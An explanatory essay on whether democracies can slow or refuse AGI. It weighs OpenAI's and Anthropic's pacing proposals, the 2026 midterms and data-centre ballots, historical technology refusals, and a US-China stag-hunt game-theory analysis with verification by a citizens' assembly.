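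Perplexity would be a risky basis for a law. According to Faisal, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains models make by reasoning at length. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argues that companies could easily game it. He also expects a limit on perplexity to push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A developer could then make its model much more capable without changing the score regulators were monitoring.

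The proposal also lacks an enforcer. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. OpenAI has been more specific before. In 2023, it expected that superintelligence would eventually need an international authority with the power to inspect systems and restrict their use. In September 2026, it asked governments to establish shared standards for "when and how development should slow or stop". So the company may still want governments to enforce the limits, even though its latest statement doesn't give them that role.

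Without enforcement, a company that had fallen behind would have the most to gain by breaking the agreement. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They don't suggest how to make that decision, but a legislature could act on their statement by setting the first limit.

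### Whether companies should design their own restraints

Karpf answered Amodei's September essay by asking who should do the pacing. He thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic wants government to make its rivals run the tests it already runs. He also expects Anthropic to revise the proposals if they get in its way.

Amodei compares the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company. If they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf fears a repeat of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts. He would rather see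 existing agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the law more aggressively.

The best answer to Karpf is that a company can propose a rule without enforcing it. In November, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation "as a complete solution", because a single company that didn't follow the others could endanger the public. His outline would require companies to use evaluators and would let government block training. Legislators also need to learn from people who know how frontier models work, and they can make a company's proposal stricter. For example, Congress could pay evaluators from a levy on all developers, much as fees from national banks fund one of their main regulators, and bar evaluators from working for those developers for several years afterwards.

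This answer works only if legislators are willing to go beyond what the companies suggest. Anthropic's circulated bill was much weaker than the outline Amodei published six weeks later, so a company's essays are a poor guide to the law it will accept. Before listing his principles, Amodei also rules out stopping AI development, so a Congress that used his outline as its agenda could debate how to build AGI without considering whether to build it.

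### AI in the 2026 midterms

Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for the AI industry* (2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will take control in January. Democrats who took hard lines on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

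AI's part in these results is easy to overstate. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal in which only 1% named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest figure for any issue. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises an analysis by the journalist Casey Newton, who mentions high prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran as well as AI.

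Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost at that point had records of promoting AI. This does little to show that promoting AI caused their defeats unless Republicans who kept their seats were less keen on AI, and a national swing would have defeated many of the 13 anyway.

When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry less about anything specific in AI than about a world that seemed "less and less in their control". The new majority can reasonably claim support for stricter regulation, but it can't claim that voters have decided about AGI, since hardly any of them were voting on it.

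AI companies and investors tried to influence the result through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that these groups spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

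The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

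In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Campaign money can still influence politicians without winning elections. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, argues that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs get much of their leverage from lawmakers' fear of them, and that their defeats have weakened that leverage. The same may be true of AI money. But voters who wanted neither industry-funded network to shape AI law had no comparable organisation of their own.

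The new Congress will also need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs quoted by Stanton, expects Trump's administration to veto any AI regulation. But Shakeel Hashim of Transformer predicts that a bill on frontier models will pass in early 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it.

### What votes on data centres can decide

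On the same day, some Americans voted directly on data centres, which AI depends on. The measures they approved included five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). Voters in Grove City, Ohio, gave themselves a say over very large developments, including any that would need more than 20 megawatts of power.

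The total of 40 measures makes the opposition look a little broader than it was. Nine had no legal force, and four concerned separate pieces of land in the same Ohio town. Opponents also tend to organise ballots where they expect to win. But voters in ten states reached much the same conclusion, which is strong evidence that many communities don't want data centres nearby.

Votes on data centers are weaker evidence of what people think about AGI than of what they think about data centers. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that the main concerns were electricity costs, land use and local control. Someone who wants AGI but doesn't want a data center near her home would vote the same way as someone who wants nobody to build AGI.

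A town's ban is also more likely to move a data centre elsewhere than to stop a model from being developed. Newton points out that companies can take their data centres to other states, to other countries or "even into space". If enough places refused, computing power would become scarcer and AI would probably advance more slowly. But a shortage would affect a hospital's software as well as a frontier developer's next model, and the companies would decide which uses to give up.

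Voters could address AGI more directly in California, where they can pass state laws by ballot initiative. Campaigners who collected enough signatures could propose a law requiring companies to get the legislature's approval before training a model above a certain capability in the state. If it passed, companies might challenge it in court or train their models elsewhere, but voters would still have decided whether elected representatives should control this training.

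### A publicly funded developer

Legislatures can also spend money on AI, for example on the publicly funded developer that Lazar and Pascal want. Without investors to repay, this developer could work longer on safety or concentrate on systems for medical research.

A publicly funded AGI project would need an enormous number of chips and the electricity to run them, researchers willing to work for far less than private companies would pay, and enough security to stop other countries from stealing its models. Its funding would also have to survive a change of government, since training and testing a series of models takes years.

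The National AI Research Resource, the closest thing the United States has, falls far short of this. In January 2023, a federal task force proposed that the government spend $2.6 billion on it over six years. OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in more than that in ten days at their July 2026 revenue rate. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024, relying partly on computing power and other resources donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

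The resource shares computers, data and software among many university researchers and students, whereas a frontier developer concentrates its computing power on a few very large models. Even a much bigger budget wouldn't make the resource an AGI developer unless Congress also changed its mission. California's SB 53 provides for a group to plan a similar public computing cluster, called CalCompute.

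Public institutions can train models. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose training data and methods anyone can inspect. It was much less capable than the best commercial models, but a public developer could be useful without matching them, because its staff could tell legislators which of the companies' claims about safety and cost were true. Cohen thinks it is important to have "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies".

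Public ownership would not guarantee public control. In August 2025, the American government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, belonged entirely to the government, yet very few members of Congress knew what they were paying for. A secret AGI project under a president's command might be even less accountable to the public than OpenAI is.

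Public control of a publicly funded AGI developer would depend on its charter. Congress could require the developer to publish its goals and safety tests, include members of the public on its board, and obtain a vote of both houses before training a model above a set capability. Without such terms, the developer might become just another competitor in the race to build AGI, funded by taxpayers.

Even a well-run public developer would control only its own models. If it decided not to build AGI, OpenAI and Anthropic could carry on. Congress would have to extend the requirement for a vote to private companies. That would take far less money than a new laboratory but much more political agreement.

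## Whether a public decision to slow or refuse AGI could hold

If Congress required its own approval before any company built AGI, a later Congress might repeal the law. A company in another country might also build AGI anyway, and Americans would have to live with it despite having refused it. Lazar and Pascal's premise that AGI is a choice depends on how likely these outcomes are, because if somebody will build AGI whatever any public decides, a country can choose only whether to build it first.

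Lazar and Pascal offer human cloning as an example of a technology that societies held back. Genetic engineering in the 1970s and nuclear power in Austria are useful comparisons too, because ordinary citizens took part in both decisions.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some feared that altered bacteria could escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows they complied. The following February, about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with laboratory precautions that matched the danger. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research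 it funded.

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. The scientists settled how to do recombinant DNA research safely, but nobody asked the public whether it wanted the research done.

When Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted such work for about seven months. The city appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom worked in the field. They spent more than 100 hours on the subject and questioned scientists from both sides. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the federal rules, with some extra safeguards. The council made these recommendations law and banned the most dangerous class of experiments.

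The ban on that class is still in force, and Cambridge has become one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The board's work is also evidence that lay people can handle technical questions, since its members reached conclusions close to the experts'. But they approved most of the research, so their example can't show whether a refusal would have lasted.

The rules did favour people who found methods that avoided their restrictions. In 1978 a Harvard team was racing to make human insulin in bacteria. Its method used human genetic material, which then required the strictest containment, so the team had to fly to a military laboratory in England. Genentech, a Californian start-up, built the gene from chemicals, which the rules treated more leniently. Genentech won the race, though Harvard could tolerate the loss.

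### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Governments reacted quickly to the prospect of human cloning. President Clinton barred federal funding for it within two weeks, European countries opened a treaty against it for signature in January 1998, and Britain passed a ban in 2001. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. A reader commenting on Audrey Tang's *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026) credits the declaration with leading countries to ban human cloning, though several important bans predate it.

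Nearly 30 years after the birth of Dolly the sheep, nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. The refusal to clone humans has lasted even in the United States, where Congress never passed a ban because its members disagreed about cloning embryos for research. But bans on human cloning have faced little pressure, because few people want to clone themselves and the method was extremely unreliable, with Dolly the only lamb from 277 attempts.

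The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke such a consensus by helping to create the first gene-edited babies, which he announced in 2018. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no wave of imitators followed. Three children with edited genes have little effect on anyone else's life, so the norm could survive the violation. But a company that secretly built AGI could run thousands of copies of it, so one violation might defeat the purpose of a ban.

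### Zwentendorf

Austria had finished building its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky put its opening to a binding referendum. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% of voters said no, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than against the reactor.

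The reactor has never run, although such a narrow result looked easy to reverse. Parliament banned nuclear power a month after the vote, and in 1985 supporters of the plant tried to lift the ban but fell short of the two-thirds majority they needed. The Chernobyl disaster ended the debate over the ban the following year, and Austria put the ban in its constitution in 1999.

Zwentendorf is the clearest of these examples of a public refusing a technology and making the refusal last. It also shows that voters can reject a technology after others have paid for it, so the billions of dollars invested in AGI may not have settled the question. But Austria gave up little by refusing. It built a coal-fired power station nearby and could import electricity, some of it from countries with nuclear reactors. Despite bitter protests, Austrians also could not stop the Czech Republic from starting up a nuclear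 plant in 2000 at Temelín, about 60 kilometres from the border.

### How AGI compares

| Technology | Commercial value | Military value | Ease of detection | Capable actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | Large, but mostly still to come | Considerable, for biological weapons | Hard, because an ordinary laboratory is enough | Dozens of laboratories, and soon hundreds |
| Human reproductive cloning | Small | Almost none | Hard until a child is born | Many fertility and animal-cloning laboratories could try |
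| Zwentendorf | The output of one power station | None to speak of | Very easy | One operator |
| AGI | Enormous | Possibly decisive | Data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not | A few companies at the frontier, with others months behind |

AGI would be harder to give up than any of these because it is worth much more. Someone who refuses cloning loses very little, but a government that refuses AGI may believe it is giving up faster growth, new medicines and the strongest army in the world.

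A refusal of AGI is easier to enforce, at least for now, because few actors are capable of building it. Most of the world's advanced chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, so a few governments acting together could limit the supply. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they show up on satellite photographs and use a great deal of electricity. However, an inspector can't tell from outside whether a data centre is training a more powerful model or running an existing one for a hospital.

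This advantage may not last. If publicly available models stay only months behind the best ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor estimate, the number of capable actors could grow quickly. Patel and Wilson, writing for Tech Policy Press, warn against comparisons with nuclear weapons because AI is moving faster, is more widely distributed and is less controlled by states. Hundreds of millions of people also already use AI, while private individuals never had nuclear weapons.

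Recombinant DNA is the only one of the three technologies with much military value, and the participants at Asilomar avoided discussing its military uses. None of the cases therefore tested what a democracy would do if it believed that refusing a technology could make it lose a war.

### The fear of handing over the lead

Someone could agree with Lazar and Pascal that the public has every right to refuse AGI and still think that refusing would be a disaster. If a rival builds AGI anyway, the country that refused faces the same danger of a machine escaping human control, gets fewer of the benefits, and depends on the rival's goodwill. If AI can speed up its own development, a lead of a few months might become impossible to close, and an authoritarian government might use that lead to make its power permanent. A democracy also has to slow down in public, so its rivals can easily learn of its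 decision, but it may struggle to find out what they are doing.

A national law can solve the same problem among companies by binding every developer in the country, but nobody can pass such a law for the world.

The history of biological weapons gives the objection some support. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning these weapons, but it did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which used genetic engineering. Western governments were suspicious but lacked firm evidence until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

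The American refusal of biological weapons still held. President Nixon had renounced them in 1969, before there was any treaty, and the country lost little by holding back alone because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country could not tolerate being alone in refusing AGI if AGI gave its owner a decisive advantage over every other weapon, including nuclear ones.

President Trump has made this objection the basis of American policy. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for the industry to pace itself, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted a need for some regulation without saying what it should be, and suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks.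 He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" talking about "things that won't happen".

Other governments showed little support for a slowdown. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media described it as an American strategy to contain China, while European governments said that halting AI was not an option. Washington and Beijing thus each suspected that the other would gain from a slowdown.

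Trump's own Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has weakened the case for hurrying. In November he said that China was trying to develop its own chips and was "probably many years behind", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He still wanted American companies to keep their lead, as the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A lead in chips doesn't guarantee an equal lead in models, and Chinese developers have done well with weaker hardware. But if Bessent is roughly right, the United States could give up some of its lead to make time for safety or public deliberation without falling behind. Fear of China is a stronger argument against refusing AGI permanently than against delaying it by a year.

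### The talks between Washington and Beijing

A slowdown that both the United States and China joined would avoid the problem, and their leaders met twice in the autumn of 2026. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. The channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other.

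The White House also announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. This makes the word less useful for drafting an international ban on superintelligence, because it would now seem to include chatbots too.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and took much the same positions. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes him as saying in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. The same week, his Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

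Bessent said the main result was an agreement that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. Compliance would be hard to check, because a human who approves a machine's every recommendation within seconds is only nominally involved. Both leaders also give up little by agreeing, since neither wants software to start a war without his approval.

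These talks show that the two governments can agree on AI when they have to give up almost nothing. They have announced no limit on how fast either country develops AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, but the unfinished business Bessent's officials have described is mostly about tariffs.

### Why the race might be a stag hunt

Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, think the rivalry objection misunderstands the race. They see American companies competing with each other within a wider contest between the United States and China. The rivalry with China is the companies' best excuse for continuing to race each other, because they can answer any proposal for binding rules by saying that China would win.

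People often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other side does. Landemore and Tang instead compare it to a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag would escape. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter would leave only out of fear that another was about to.

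The stag is AI that companies develop slowly enough to make safe, and the hare is the lead one country can gain by continuing to race. The payoffs are invented to illustrate the argument. In each cell, the first number is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **The United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

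If the United States knew that China would pace, it would pace too, because a payoff of 4 is better than 3. If it knew that China would race, it would race too, because 2 is better than 0. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are both stable, so each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

If China paces with probability p, pacing gives the United States an average of 4p, since it gets 4 if China paces and nothing if China races. Racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p is at least two-thirds. A government that saw a 50% chance of China pacing would race, even though it would prefer that both countries paced.

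Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner gets lasting control of the world's most powerful technology. The average payoff from racing becomes 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is greater than 4p for every possible value of p.

| Chance that China paces | Pacing | Racing, if racing alone is worth 3 | Racing, if racing alone is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.0 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
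| 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Two-thirds | 2.67 | 2.67 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

That one change turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries race and get 2 each, although each would prefer the 4 it would get if both paced. Trust no longer helps, because a government does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will pace.

### Which payoffs are real

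Landemore and Tang point out that Altman and Musk quickly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, and that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to support an international slowdown. These calls are weaker evidence for a stag hunt than they seem, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer a shared slowdown to a race and so have reason to call for one. The two games differ in what players would do if they were sure their rivals had stopped. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests that he would keep racing.

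Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous AGI is. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 if all goes well, but adds a chance q of a catastrophe that the winner would value at −10. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − q) − 10q, or 5 − 15q, which is less than the 4 from a shared slowdown once q exceeds one in 15, or about 7%. The game then becomes a stag hunt again. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic quoted by Tang, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. His estimate covers all the danger from AI, not just the part that racing adds, but people who share it could easily see the situation as a stag hunt, while Trump sees it as a contest to win.

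But both governments have to see it that way. If China's leaders believed that racing alone was worth 5, they would race whatever the Americans did. The United States would then get 0 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it would race too, however much it feared the result.

Who makes the decision also affects the payoffs. The head of an AI company might gain a fortune and a place in history by winning, while most people would gain much less and run the same risk of dying. Americans also seem less anxious than their president about competing with China, judging by AP-NORC's poll. A public vote could therefore turn one side of a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by replacing executives' payoffs with voters'. It wouldn't change China's side, since Chinese citizens won't get a vote.

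Governments can also change the payoffs deliberately. Eight days before her essay with Landemore appeared, Tang wrote that under voluntary pledges, whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead. She proposed shared rules like those of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harming the ozone layer. Besides reassuring its members, the treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. In the example, a similar penalty worth more than 1 would lower the payoff for racing alone from 5 to below 4. But manufacturers soon had substitutes for the chemicals, and a country that wants AGI may not accept a substitute.

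Tang's partial answer is to slow only some kinds of AI. In a Japanese television interview summarised in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), she suggests continuing to accelerate safe uses such as translation, and giving them the computing power meant for systems no one can understand. Both countries would then give up less by slowing down. They would have to agree on which systems belong in which group, and a model good enough to discover new medicines might belong in both.

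Making cheating easier to catch would help even more. If inspectors could warn the United States early that China had resumed racing, the United States could resume too before falling far behind, and the payoff from pacing alone might rise from 0 to 1. In the original stag hunt, the United States would then need only a one-half chance of Chinese cooperation to justify pacing, down from two-thirds.

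A democracy could use such warnings to make its decision conditional. Congress could pass a law limiting AI development for as long as China observed the same limit, so American voters would not have to choose between racing and holding back alone. But conditions can also prevent an agreement from taking effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests must be ratified by 44 named countries before it takes effect, and 30 years later it is still not in force. A conditional law would also need someone to certify that China was complying, and neither government is likely to trust the other to do it.

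### An assembly as a witness

Landemore and Tang think a slowdown needs verification and a witness whom every side believes, and they propose a global citizens' assembly as the witness. They regard the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit as a start on verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the danger thresholds they apply, so a rival company has little reason to trust the evaluators' findings, and the Chinese government has even less reason.

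The assembly's hundred members, chosen by lottery, could not do the technical work themselves. They would have to rely on inspectors to count chips, measure the electricity a data centre uses and examine training records. If a company hid a data centre from the inspectors, the assembly would not know about it either.

Inspectors can't settle everything, though. Suppose they find that an American company has used 5% more computing power than the agreed limit, and the company blames a failed run that it had to restart. The inspectors can confirm the figure, but somebody has to decide whether the breach was serious enough to free China from its own promise. An American agency would probably be lenient and a Chinese one severe. An assembly whose members gain nothing from either country's lead could set the limits beforehand, hear both sides and publish its reasons. Xiyue recommends assemblies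 for this kind of review.

Its verdict might also carry more weight at home. If American voters heard only from their own government that China was cheating, they would have reason to doubt it, because the claim would suit anyone who wanted to resume the race. Confirmation from ordinary people in dozens of countries would be harder to dismiss.

All this assumes that both governments would trust the assembly. If its membership matched the world's population, Chinese members would far outnumber American ones, and the US government would suspect the Chinese government of instructing them. Organisers could choose members only from countries outside the race, but an assembly without Americans or Chinese would no longer represent everyone AGI would affect.

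A neutral body of experts might win trust more easily. In 1986, American scientists working with a private environmental group set up seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site, by agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. They helped to show that outsiders could monitor a test ban, which the American government doubted at the time. Both sides could check the instruments, so the scientists' independence mattered less than it would for a group that could offer only its own judgement. The assembly would therefore work best alongside an international inspectorate, which would establish what had happened so that the assembly could decide whether it was acceptable.

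Even a trusted inspector can't make a government act on the findings. In March 2003 the head of the UN's nuclear agency reported that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and the United States invaded less than two weeks later. In a prisoner's dilemma, proof that one country was slowing down would even make racing more tempting for the other, unless racing brought a penalty.

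The agreements announced after the two summits don't provide for inspections, so an assembly that met now would have very little to witness. It could still draft the limits and define what counts as a breach, since neither task requires access to data centres. The two governments would then have a standard that neither had written, if they ever wanted one.
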